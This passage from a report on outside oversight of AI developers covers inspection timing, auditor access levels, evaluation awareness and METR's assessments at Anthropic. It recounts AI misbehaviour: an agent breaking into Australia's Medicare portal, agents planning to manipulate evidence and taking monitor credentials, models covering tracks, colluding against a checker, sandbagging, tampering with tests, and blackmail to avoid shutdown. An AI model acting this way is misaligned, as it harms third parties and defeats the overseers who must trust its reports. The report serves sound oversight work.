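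Findings about unfinished models are also hard to interpret. A checkpoint that lies to users may have a problem that later training corrects. Apollo itself says that a rise and later fall in ordinary misbehaviour of this kind is less likely to indicate competent scheming. Checking more often also produces more false alarms. If each check wrongly flags a healthy model 5% of the time, twenty independent checks during training have a 1 − 0.95²⁰ chance of at least one false alarm, or about 64%. Checkpoints from the same run resemble each other, so the true figure would be lower, but a developer could still face several warnings about a model that turns out fine. If it had to stop training for each one, it would soon resent the evaluators, so a mid-training finding is better treated as a reason to investigate than as a reason to stop.

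Testing can also cause harm. OpenAI has disclosed that two outside partners ran evaluations in which model activity went beyond the intended boundaries. Testing every checkpoint would require the same precautions each time as testing a finished model, including a secure test environment and someone watching it.

### How often is often enough?

Some simple arithmetic shows how the interval between inspections affects the chance of catching a temporary problem. Suppose that a problem lasts D days, that inspectors visit every T days, and that they see only what is happening on the day they visit. If the problem is equally likely to start on any day between visits, then

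P(a visit falls within the problem) = D / T, up to a maximum of 1.

If a faulty grader rewards a model for tampering with its tests and staff replace the grader after 14 days, an annual inspection has about a 4% chance (14/365) of falling within that period.

If the company keeps its logs for R days, a visit can still uncover the problem up to R days after it ends, which raises the chance of detection to (D + R) / T. With 90 days of logs, the chance is 104/365, or about 28%.

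| Interval between visits | Chance with no logs | Chance with 90 days of logs |
|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 4% | 28% |
| 182 days | 8% | 57% |
| 91 days | 15% | 100% |
| 30 days | 47% | 100% |
| 7 days | 100% | 100% |

If inspectors visited once a year, the company would need to keep its logs for 351 days to guarantee that they could see the 14-day episode. Storing the logs would probably cost less than a second team of inspectors. With complete records, annual inspections would cover every episode, but on average about six months after it began.

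These probabilities cover only the timing step in the chain of detection, and the formula assumes that problems start at random. But a company that knows the inspection date can postpone a risky experiment until the following week. Unannounced visits on random dates, averaging one a year, would still have about a 4% chance of catching the 14-day episode, but the company could not plan around them.

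Records of past tests have already helped to uncover incidents after the fact. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 past cybersecurity evaluation runs and found three cases in which models had reached real systems, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed until Anthropic told them. The article recommends that customers who buy such tests insist on records good enough to show, months later, whether a fault in the test environment affected their runs.

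Annual inspections look infrequent compared with the pace of model releases. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, according to 9to5Mac, and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, according to Reuters. At one release every 21 days, a company would release about 17 models between annual inspections. An inspector who examined the whole company at each release would have a 67% chance of arriving during a problem that lasted 14 days. A tester who could examine only the finished model would gain much less from frequent releases, because the problem may lie in the training of a different model.

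### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, was researching medical spending. After failing to obtain non-public data from another government institute, it retrieved public and non-public data from the Medicare portal. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

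| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 84 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff read the email | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability and alerts Australia's cyber intelligence service | 89 |
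| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office | 93 |

The count starts from 18 June, the date Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The breach happened early on 19 June in Australian time, so counting from that date, the email came 83 days later.

For most of the 84 days, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done, and better monitoring might have shortened that period. But for the last 29 days, its security team had already documented the breach, and only reporting it sooner could have shortened the delay. OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, but admits it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The email reporting the breach went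 to an inbox for public tip-offs, which staff checked once a day.

The delay also depends on who needed to act. OpenAI could restrict its agents once it knew about the breach in August, but only the Australian government could repair the portal, and it did not know until September. An outside evaluator at OpenAI who spotted the breach in July would have helped Australia only if the evaluator or OpenAI had warned the government. Services Australia could also have discovered the breach itself, and Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had not detected it.

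Periodic visits would have been nearly useless for catching the agent during the intrusion. If the intrusion lasted an hour, an annual snapshot would have had about a 1 in 8,760 chance of coinciding with it. OpenAI found it after the Hugging Face breach led the company to review what Information Age describes as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". If OpenAI had deleted its logs after 30 days, the evidence would probably have been gone by the time of that review.

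### What should set off a check?

An overseer can examine a model on fixed dates or when certain events occur. AISI has proposed testing whenever risk may have risen significantly. Its examples include a model that exceeds the previous best on general benchmarks during training or deployment, a major change after release such as a new tool or a longer context window, and an advance elsewhere that lets users get more out of an existing model. The table compares the main options.

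| Trigger | Useful for | Main weakness | Who knows it has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar date | Staffing, procedures, keeping of logs | Misses short problems | Everyone |
| Compute threshold | Very large training runs | Misses dangerous models that need less computing power | The developer |
| Capability threshold | New dangerous skills | Someone has to keep testing for them | Whoever runs the tests |
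| Start of a large training run | Plans, graders, monitoring | No new model to test yet | The developer |
| Internal deployment | Agents with access to company systems | Misses harm during training and earlier tests | The developer |
| Public release | Misuse and safeguards | Misses earlier harm | Everyone |
| Incident | Related cases that nobody has reported | Too late for the first victim | Whoever notices it |

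Legislators like compute thresholds because a developer can estimate in advance whether it will cross one. But these thresholds are a crude guide to danger, since later fine-tuning and new tools can make a model much more capable with little extra computing power. A capability threshold is closer to what the overseer cares about, but the overseer can learn little about a model's tendency to deceive from its skills.

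The start of a training run is the best time to make sure that the company will keep the right records, even though there is nothing to test yet. An inspector who arrives later cannot recover logs that nobody kept. An outsider could also ask then which checkpoints the company will save, and who it will tell if the model starts to exploit its graders.

Internal deployment is the most useful moment for a thorough test, but also the hardest to define. Apollo Research warns that companies may discover what a model can do through their staff's everyday use, before anyone has assessed it properly. That use usually spreads gradually, from a few researchers to a team and then to the whole company, so a rule has to specify when in that process the test must happen. METR's minimum, a test before widespread internal use, would have come too late for the Hugging Face breach, which happened while OpenAI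 was still evaluating the model. It would be safer to require a check before a model is first able to use tools, even in a closed test environment. This check could be short and focus on the environment and the monitoring, with a fuller test of the model before more staff get access.

An overseer can use incidents to decide where to look, and the search can uncover much more than the original problem, as it did in Australia's case. But somebody has to notice an incident before the overseer can respond to it, so the overseer also needs reviews on fixed dates.

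An outsider can tell when a set date arrives or a model is publicly released, but usually only the developer knows when a training run starts or a model is first used internally. A rule that relies on either of these internal events therefore needs to require the developer to notify the overseer beforehand, and to give the overseer access to records that would reveal a missed notification.

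## What can an overseer find at each level of access?

An overseer with a wide mandate and good timing still sees only what the developer shows it, which can range from the chat window that any customer uses to the messages that engineers send each other. Each level of access tends to reveal problems that the one below leaves hidden, but an overseer can be given a higher level without a lower one. For example, the outsiders who investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach had six days on site and no access to the model, according to The New Indian Express' *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*. They could study what the agents had done, but they could not rerun the events with one detail changed to see what difference it made.

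### The case for looking beyond outputs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) made the first full case for deeper access. At the time, outside auditors of the leading models mostly had black-box access. The paper compares this with two alternatives. White-box access lets auditors examine the model's weights, its activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes an input) and its gradients (which show how a small change to the input or the weights would change the output). "Outside-the-box" access gives them information about how the company built the model and uses it, such as code, training data, documentation and internal test results.

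With black-box access, an auditor has to guess which inputs will cause trouble, whereas an auditor with gradients can use them to search for those inputs. A black-box auditor also can't easily tell from an output which part of the system produced it. For example, a refusal may come from the model or from a separate filter in front of it. An auditor who can't find the cause of a failure can't help the developer much in fixing it. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to publish what access they had, because finding no problems after a month with the weights is stronger evidence than finding none after a week with the chat interface.

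*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more cautious. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and asks in which contexts an auditor needs more. Black-box tests carry fewer risks than deeper access, are easy to repeat, and work on any kind of model. The two papers agree that an auditor needs at least black-box access, and differ mainly over who has to justify deeper access. But one argument for black-box testing, that its results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, has become less convincing, because it holds only if the model behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested.

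### The public interface and the unguarded model

A tester using the public interface can find out what any customer could get the model to do. If rephrasing a refused request produces instructions for a weapon, a criminal can get them the same way. But the tester cannot tell from a refusal what the model could do without its filters.

What an overseer finds also depends heavily on how the model is tested. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) criticise the standard practice of using questionnaires to ask a model about its values or what it would do in a hypothetical situation. An AI agent can carry out the actions it is asked about, so it poses a much greater risk, and its answers may be a poor guide to its conduct. A model might say it would never tamper with a test suite, then do so when it has a folder of code and a task it can't finish. Testing agents is harder, though. Anka Reuel, who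 studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results have many more sources of variation when several agents work together than when a single model is tested.

When the developer switches off the safeguards, a tester can measure what the model can do, which is OpenAI's stated reason for lowering safeguards in some outside cyber evaluations. But the measurement is valid only if the model is trying, because a model that deliberately underperforms (known as sandbagging) gives the same wrong answers as one that lacks the skill.

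### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness matters most for alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, because a model with bad intentions has a reason to hide them. For a November 2026 measurement in METR's *Notes*, three researchers had AI agents investigate 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. They found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. Often the model notices that its surroundings look fake, or that the task is a honeypot, a temptation to misbehave that the testers planted.

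A short calculation shows how much this can weaken a clean result. Let *m* be the chance, before the test, that the model is misaligned; *d* the chance that the test exposes a misaligned model that does not recognise it; and *a* the chance that a misaligned model recognises the test and behaves well. If a well-behaved model always passes, then

P(misaligned | clean result) = *m*(1 − (1 − *a*)*d*) / [*m*(1 − (1 − *a*)*d*) + (1 − *m*)]

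Suppose that *m* is 10% and *d* is 90%. These numbers are only illustrative.

| Chance that a misaligned model recognises the test | Chance that it is misaligned after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.8% |
| 90% | 9.2% |
| 100% | 10.0% |

A clean result cuts the suspicion to about a ninth of what it was if the model never recognises the test, but is almost worthless if the model nearly always does. Running more tests helps less when one team builds them all in the same style, because they tend to share the same giveaways, and a model that recognises one test will probably recognise the rest.

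An overseer who sees only outputs also has no good way to estimate *a*, since the model does not have to mention its suspicions. Measuring *a* on well-behaved models could be misleading. Redwood Research points out that success in aligning a model and success in assessing it may be less independent than one might hope. Redwood argues that if Anthropic's Mythos Preview had come out of training misaligned, one should also expect the assessments of it to be less reliable than other evidence suggests.

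A model can also pass an alignment test without detecting that it is being tested. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training taught the models to game them.

Outputs can also make a model look worse than it is. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, a July 2025 report by the UK AI Security Institute criticised many tests for scheming for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. In one well-known experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair unless he cancelled plans to shut it down. The researchers had set out to make the model do this and had closed off its other options. Aengus Lynch, the lead author, defended the experiment as a way to show people what the risks look like. That is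 a fair defence of a demonstration, but an overseer needs to know how often a model does such things in ordinary work, which a staged experiment can't establish.

### Reading the chain of thought

An overseer who can read a model's full reasoning can sometimes find out why the model did something. Customers often see only a summary of that reasoning, or none of it. In August 2025 OpenAI let METR examine GPT-5's chains of thought, and METR noticed that the model was somewhat aware of being evaluated. METR said it could not have obtained this kind of evidence without that access. In the Hugging Face incident, agents left signs of deception in their notes, including plans to manipulate evidence, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. Zak Korman, who runs a monitoring-systems company, compared such reasoning to malware that announces that it is malware, and told the magazine that it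 is the most reliable sign of a problem.

An overseer reading the chain of thought won't see reasoning that the model leaves out or disguises. METR tested how far models can control what they write there. Before fine-tuning, four models followed instructions about their reasoning 2.9% of the time on average. After METR fine-tuned them on small sets of examples of following such instructions, the average rose to 8.8% on tasks unlike those in the training. Both figures are fairly reassuring, because a model that can rarely control its reasoning will struggle to hide a plan there, but a small amount of training roughly tripled the rate. Overseers who rely on the chain of thought therefore need to know how the developer's own training affected it.

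### Fine-tuning, weights and activations

Fine-tuning access lets an overseer choose examples and train the model a little further on them. This can expose sandbagging. If a few hundred examples turn a model that failed a biology test into one that passes, the model probably had the knowledge already, because so few examples could hardly have taught it. An overseer can also measure how little fine-tuning it takes to remove the model's refusals, which matters a great deal if the company plans to publish the weights or somebody might steal them. The developer can offer fine-tuning remotely without sharing the weights. But fine-tuning changes the model, so the new version's behaviour is weak evidence of what the original would choose to do.

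With access to activations, an overseer can look for signs of deception that never appear in the text. A common method is to record a model's activations on examples of honest and dishonest answers, train a small classifier to separate the two, and run it on new cases. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four outside assessors, sells a product that uses such classifiers, and Inc. Russia reports that their signal is harder to fake than outward behaviour. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, from the advocacy group Secure AI Now, cites a case in which internal features for "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion" were active. A feature is a pattern of activations that researchers have linked to a concept. The labels are the researchers' interpretation, and a feature for manipulation might also respond when a model reads about a con artist.

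An overseer can't learn from the weights which faulty grader rewarded the model for tampering, or whether the company has another model with the same fault. Even a close examination may miss the flaw. Researchers test their methods with auditing games, in which one team gives a model a flaw and another tries to find it. Redwood Research notes that the auditing games cited in a report on Mythos Preview failed to catch a deliberately misaligned model of about the same ability. It also doubts that the games were representative of the real assessment, so the failure is a warning about the methods but doesn't show how often they miss real problems.

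### Records, documents and people

Training records can show where a bad habit came from. If a model learned to tamper with its tests, the grader's code and scores would show that tampering earned high marks, and a series of checkpoints would show roughly when the habit appeared. Transcripts of agents' everyday work inside the company are especially valuable because of evaluation awareness, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. An agent fixing a real bug in the company's code is not being tested, although it might wrongly suspect that it is.

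An overseer who relies on logs will miss anything they leave out. METR warned in its *Updates* on 6 October 2026 that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and it wants companies to treat their logging and monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure. The New Indian Express reported that some days after the Hugging Face breach, agents obtained the credentials for the security monitoring tool meant to watch them.

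With access to internal documents, an overseer can examine the company as well as the model. The documents may show that managers knew about a fault before a release, or that the monitoring covers fewer agents than a public safety report implies. But they won't show some decisions, because people made them in conversation and never wrote them down.

Staff can fill some of those gaps. An engineer might mention, for example, that her team turns off a slow monitor before deadlines. But staff can't report a problem that no one at the company has noticed, and those who fear for their jobs may keep quiet about what they have noticed. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet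 safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account and said it remained committed to working with outside assessors. Whoever is right about the dismissals, an overseer will hear less from nervous staff than from confident staff, and may not realize that they are holding back.

The rules for conversations between overseers and developers' staff vary. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees may share information with METR much as they would with a colleague, except for a few categories. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo Research can speak to.

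### What METR asked for in October 2026

METR's alignment assessment proposal of 14 October 2026 combines several levels of access. According to Mother Jones, the aim is to understand the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's AI agents. Evaluators first survey the misbehaviour the company has on record, then test whether that record understates the risk.

The second part is more unusual. A short list of incidents may reflect good behaviour, weak monitoring or a lack of opportunity to do serious harm, and evaluators need more than the company's own list to tell which. METR asks for transcripts of the agents' work and for the ability to run checkpoints (saved versions of a model) to see how each one behaves. If an earlier checkpoint readily misbehaves in a situation that never came up in the logs, the short list is partly due to luck.

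METR also says that outsiders who run their own experiments should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones reports that this would include the training code and the company's simulation tools. Without the training code, an evaluator who suspected that a particular grader had taught a model to cheat would have to ask the company to run the experiment that would settle the question. OpenAI has acknowledged that the assessment it agreed to with METR in November will be narrower than the proposal.

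The proposal gives a capacity of about 400 million input tokens a minute. Input tokens are the words and parts of words that a model reads. Someone reading 250 words a minute gets through roughly 330 tokens, so keeping up would take about 1.2 million people reading at once. A team of twelve could read about one token in 100,000.

### Depending on AI to read the evidence

Evaluators won't hire a million readers, so they have to let AI models do most of the reading. This has already happened on a smaller scale, in the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research and one of three outsiders who investigated the breach, said that the amount of data made it physically impossible to work out what had happened without AI, according to Inc. Russia. But the AI agents' analyses were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard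 to understand", he wrote in a post quoted by Mother Jones.

Such errors are a bigger problem when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose an AI reviewer reads 10 million transcripts, of which 100 contain serious misbehaviour. It catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. People would then have to check about 10,090 flagged transcripts to find 90 real cases, and the reviewer would have missed ten more. If the evaluators read a random 1,000 of the nearly 10 million transcripts it passed, they would have only about a 0.1% chance of finding any of those ten. Spot checks are therefore a poor way to estimate how much the reviewer misses. Hiding known examples of misbehaviour among the transcripts and counting how many it catches works better, but only for the kinds of misbehaviour that somebody has thought of.

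A model might also try to deceive the model that reads its work. METR judged in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that disabling or fooling monitors would be very hard for the models of the time. That summer's incidents made this judgment less reassuring. Simon Willison, a technology blogger who has followed them closely, told Inc. Russia that models had already worked together to mislead a system checking them.

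A reviewer model from the same company as the model it watches may also share its blind spots, because the two were trained in similar ways, and a fault that makes one misbehave could make the other overlook it. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes how a capable model could quietly sabotage research by changing some numbers or burying inconvenient results. A model that summarises transcripts for an evaluator would have the same opportunity. Using a rival company's model would reduce this risk, but few developers would send it their secrets unless it ran on their own machines.

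Willison prefers detailed network logs and traditional analysis tools to AI monitors. A network log records that a computer contacted an outside server, and a persuasive explanation in the agent's transcript does not change that entry, so the log is good evidence of a break-in. It is much less useful for spotting a model that subtly weakens safety research without leaving the company's network. An evaluator probably needs both logs and AI monitors, with people making the final judgement on anything serious.

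### What developers stand to lose

Developers have serious objections, which apply to different levels of access. The gravest is the risk of theft. Anyone who copies a frontier model's weights gets the product of an enormous investment and can fine-tune away the model's safeguards. Each additional person or computer with access to the weights gives an attacker another way in. Transformer notes that a malicious insider could already use a model to send that model's weights to a foreign government, and an evaluator with employee-level access is also an insider.

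But evaluators rarely need a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues discuss technical, physical and legal safeguards for deeper audits. A developer can let an auditor analyze the activations through an interface that returns only the results. For more sensitive work, the auditor can come to a secure room on the developer's premises and leave personal devices outside, and a contract can penalize leaks. A simpler arrangement is to have evaluators work only on the developer's devices, as METR's team does at Anthropic. The company can then monitor those devices as it monitors its employees' devices. But it can also see what the evaluators are looking at, which is a problem if they are investigating something the company doesn't want examined.

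Evaluators often work for several competing developers, so confidential information could also leak from one developer to another. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at once. METR separates its staff with information barriers, so that a researcher who works with public models can't open confidential material from the companies. It puts architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents in its most sensitive category. These barriers are better at restricting access to files than at stopping staff from using what they remember, and a small organisation has a limited number of specialists to divide between companies.

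Developers can also withhold whole categories of information. According to Infobae, Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material, and details of its models' architecture from METR. Each exception is reasonable but has a drawback. For example, if a company changed its architecture so that models did more of their reasoning in activations and less in words, the chain of thought would become less informative, and an evaluator unaware of the change might keep trusting it.

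Customers have not agreed to let an outside organisation read their conversations, which can contain medical questions or business plans. An evaluator mostly doesn't need these conversations to assess risks from a company's own agents, because the relevant transcripts come from internal work. It needs them more for detecting misuse by customers. The company could remove names before sharing the text, or run the evaluator's search on its own servers and return only totals. Either way, the evaluator would have to trust the company's filtering.

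Legal privilege protects confidential communication between a company and its lawyers, and a company that shows legal advice to outsiders can lose that protection in court. Evaluators usually need the facts rather than the advice, and privilege generally does not cover facts. For example, a log of what an agent did does not become privileged because somebody forwards it to a lawyer. But a company worried about lawsuits may start to run its incident reviews through its legal department and then treat everything in them as privileged. A contract that requires the company to hand over the underlying records would limit the resulting loss of access.

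Some information is too dangerous or commercially valuable to make public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this as the reason for having independent evaluators, who see material the company can't publish and share evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks. If that is right, the case for giving evaluators access gets stronger as a company withholds more from the public.

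### METR's own security incidents

All these replies depend on the evaluator keeping information confidential. On 31 August 2026, METR (2026) reported that outsiders had attacked its systems in two incidents earlier that year. METR and its security consultants believe the attackers accessed no sensitive information in either case.

In March, a researcher without access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A software flaw left the server open to the internet for several days, and an attacker stole a key that gave access to public models. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits that the model's developer had given METR for free. METR did not notice sooner partly because its evaluations normally use so much computing power that heavy use and error messages seemed routine, and partly because there was no bill for the credits.

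The second incident came closer to exposing the companies' secrets. In early May, attackers who may have been seeking access to frontier models began searching METR's public systems for weaknesses and trying to trick its staff. During the same period, METR had accidentally left a database of unpublished test results open to queries. The database was meant to hold only results from non-sensitive models, but it also contained some output from sensitive ones. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it. The attackers had probed the same service in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the flaw or read any non-public data. METR had taken the service down during its first response to the attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the flaw.

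METR has since separated its public services from its internal systems, hired a head of security and added alerts for unusual use of its keys. This account is METR's own, and METR made minor wording changes after several of the AI companies it works with read a draft. Still, the account frankly describes embarrassing mistakes, and METR's consultants checked the findings on the first incident.

Developers can fairly cite the May incident as evidence that evaluators attract attackers and sometimes put sensitive data in the wrong place. The companies have had lapses too, as when OpenAI's agents broke out of its test environment, but sharing secrets with a second organisation still gives attackers a second target. Both incidents involved systems that METR ran itself. Material that stayed on a developer's laptop or in a secure room would not have been in the exposed database. On-site access therefore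 answers much of the security objection, and evaluators who work this way can reasonably ask to see more than those who take data off-site.

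## What have evaluators working inside AI companies found?

METR has written most of the public record so far, and most of that record is about Anthropic. In about a year, its access there grew from reading drafts of a company report to working with internal data and staff for eleven weeks. METR examined the automation of research by AI twice, in quite different depth. Both times it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low but objected to how Anthropic had argued for that conclusion. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 came later, and their arrangements were less than two months old in early December.

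### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that its models are safe enough to use. An outside reviewer reads the argument, sees some of the material behind it, and judges whether the evidence supports the conclusion. A review takes little of the company's time, but the company chooses the question and supplies most of the evidence.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own initiative in ways that later contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic also claimed that the argument would hold for some future models. METR received drafts with and without Anthropic's redactions, so it could check whether the public version left out anything important. METR considered the exercise a clear step towards the outside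 scrutiny it wanted, but warned that its methods would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review. If a developer chooses everything a reviewer sees, the reviewer has little chance of noticing omissions.

In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It assessed the 11 February version and then a revision it received on 3 March, and it expected Anthropic to update the public report to match. Anthropic again shared an unredacted copy. METR also used its own evidence, including early results from unreleased tests and a measurement of the model's time horizon (the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time). Anthropic played no part in selecting this evidence, but METR learned more from it about what the model could do, and how readily it cheated, than about whether Anthropic's safeguards worked.

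METR was much more critical in May, when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with automated research and development. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Its evidence included a survey of staff who used Opus 4.6. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and earlier METR research had found that people are bad at judging such things. Anthropic had also mistakenly counted one missing answer as a "no", an error that would shift the result by five percentage points in a survey of 20 people, for example.

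METR also had a more basic objection. Anthropic had considered what would happen if a model fully automated research, but a model could greatly speed up research long before then, and the speed-up might itself be dangerous.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do the research in question, and because nobody had publicly reported since the model's release that it had automated a key field. The lack of public reports is reasonably good evidence for a model that many outsiders use. It would be almost worthless for a model that only Anthropic's staff could use, since any reports would have to come from them.

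METR saw some non-public material but was still examining someone else's summary. Anthropic's case relied on internal tests of research ability, internal monitoring for signs of faster progress, and the survey. METR noted in its updated review that it had not examined whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out of the public report.

### One month at four companies

METR chose its own questions for its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. It assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally from 16 February to 16 March, and the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without the company's permission or outside its control.

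The companies let METR test internal models, read their chains of thought and examine non-public evidence about how each company controlled its agents, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a copy of METR's own announcements. METR grouped its six main findings under means (what harm agents could do), motive (why they might try) and opportunity (whether they would get the chance). It wrote a private report for each company before publishing a joint one. The companies could decide which of their non-public facts appeared in the joint report, but had no editorial control.

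The design has two advantages over a review of a company's own argument. METR could test the models itself and ask the same questions at four companies. If only one company has a certain safeguard, for example, the other three should explain why they don't.

According to METR's June progress report, one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems, testing the software that monitors the company's agents for severe misbehaviour. The researcher found weaknesses, but METR thought they would be very hard for the models of the time to exploit.

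A conclusion like this goes out of date quickly. OpenAI traced the breach of Hugging Face to notes from early May, about seven weeks after METR's assessment window closed. Even if METR did everything right in March, there may have been nothing for it to find.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had its deepest access in a study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. If AI helps build a better model, and that model helps build the next one even faster, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them. In the extreme case, known as recursive self-improvement, an AI system develops its successor without human help.

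METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. METR's team was at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and worked the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly 28 weeks of work for one person.

METR had access to a wide range of Anthropic's internal data, according to a METR summary quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It had benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of the computing power used in training, and figures on how efficiently Anthropic's methods had used that power over the years. It also had headcounts, the amount of code that staff and some research teams produced, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys about how much AI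 helped. METR interviewed about 15 key members of staff. The two people at Anthropic who, in METR's view, know most about measuring the speed-up from AI met the team frequently and did some of the analysis.

The interviews had a wide but predefined scope that left out particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld data it considered too sensitive. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. It did so midway through the check, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR could therefore tell the public how fast capabilities were improving, but not whether the computing power for safety work was keeping up.

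#### How METR measured the acceleration

METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. It then compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 / points gained per year before October 2025

METR found an acceleration of 1.9 for Anthropic. A company would have that ratio if, for example, it gained 10 points a year before that date and 19 a year afterwards. The result depended a good deal on how METR made the comparison.

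| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate for Anthropic's models | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range under other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Estimate using models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95% confidence interval reflects the scatter in the data, assuming the method is right. The range in the row below it shows how the result changes when METR changes the method. At the low end of that range, Anthropic has hardly accelerated at all, so the 95% interval alone makes the result look more certain than it is.

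Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the figure of 1.4. Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, or Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress. An error in the earlier rate of progress can change the ratio as much as an error in the later rate. In the example above, if the company had been gaining 13.6 points a year before October 2025, the same 19 points a year afterwards would be an acceleration by a factor of only 1.4.

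METR gave other reasons why it might be overstating the speed-up. The index mostly covers well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and progress on messier work may be slower, as Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Models are also approaching perfect scores on the benchmarks, which leaves little room to show further improvement. METR thought it might equally be understating the speed-up, for example if AI had recently taken over more of the research.

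#### How much of it was due to AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If progress had gone from one unit a year to two, and the causes add up, AI would have contributed 0.8 of the extra unit, and Anthropic would have reached 1.2 units a year without it. METR regards the 80% as very uncertain and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

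Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures for their own work. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those who used the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. A few months earlier, staff using Mythos 5 had reported about half that gain. METR found such answers difficult to interpret, and some of the gap between 12 and 2 may be exaggeration.

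But both figures could be right. If AI speeds up a share *f* of the work by a factor *k* and leaves the rest as slow as before, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

With *f* at 55% and *k* at 12, the answer is about 2. With *k* at 6, it is about 1.8. On these illustrative numbers, staff could report twice the productivity while the company as a whole sped up by only about a tenth, because people would still be waiting for the parts AI did not help with. Whether AI takes over those parts as well matters most for the future. Researchers told METR that AI was mainly assisting them and could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, although they saw "signs of life".

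METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress during the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data or of computing power for experiments, and found no evidence of significant ones. It was not confident in this finding because its view of several possible bottlenecks changed more than once as Anthropic supplied more detail. If METR had stopped after three weeks, it might have published a different answer without knowing that more detail would change it, and other short assessments could run the same risk.

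### The threshold in July

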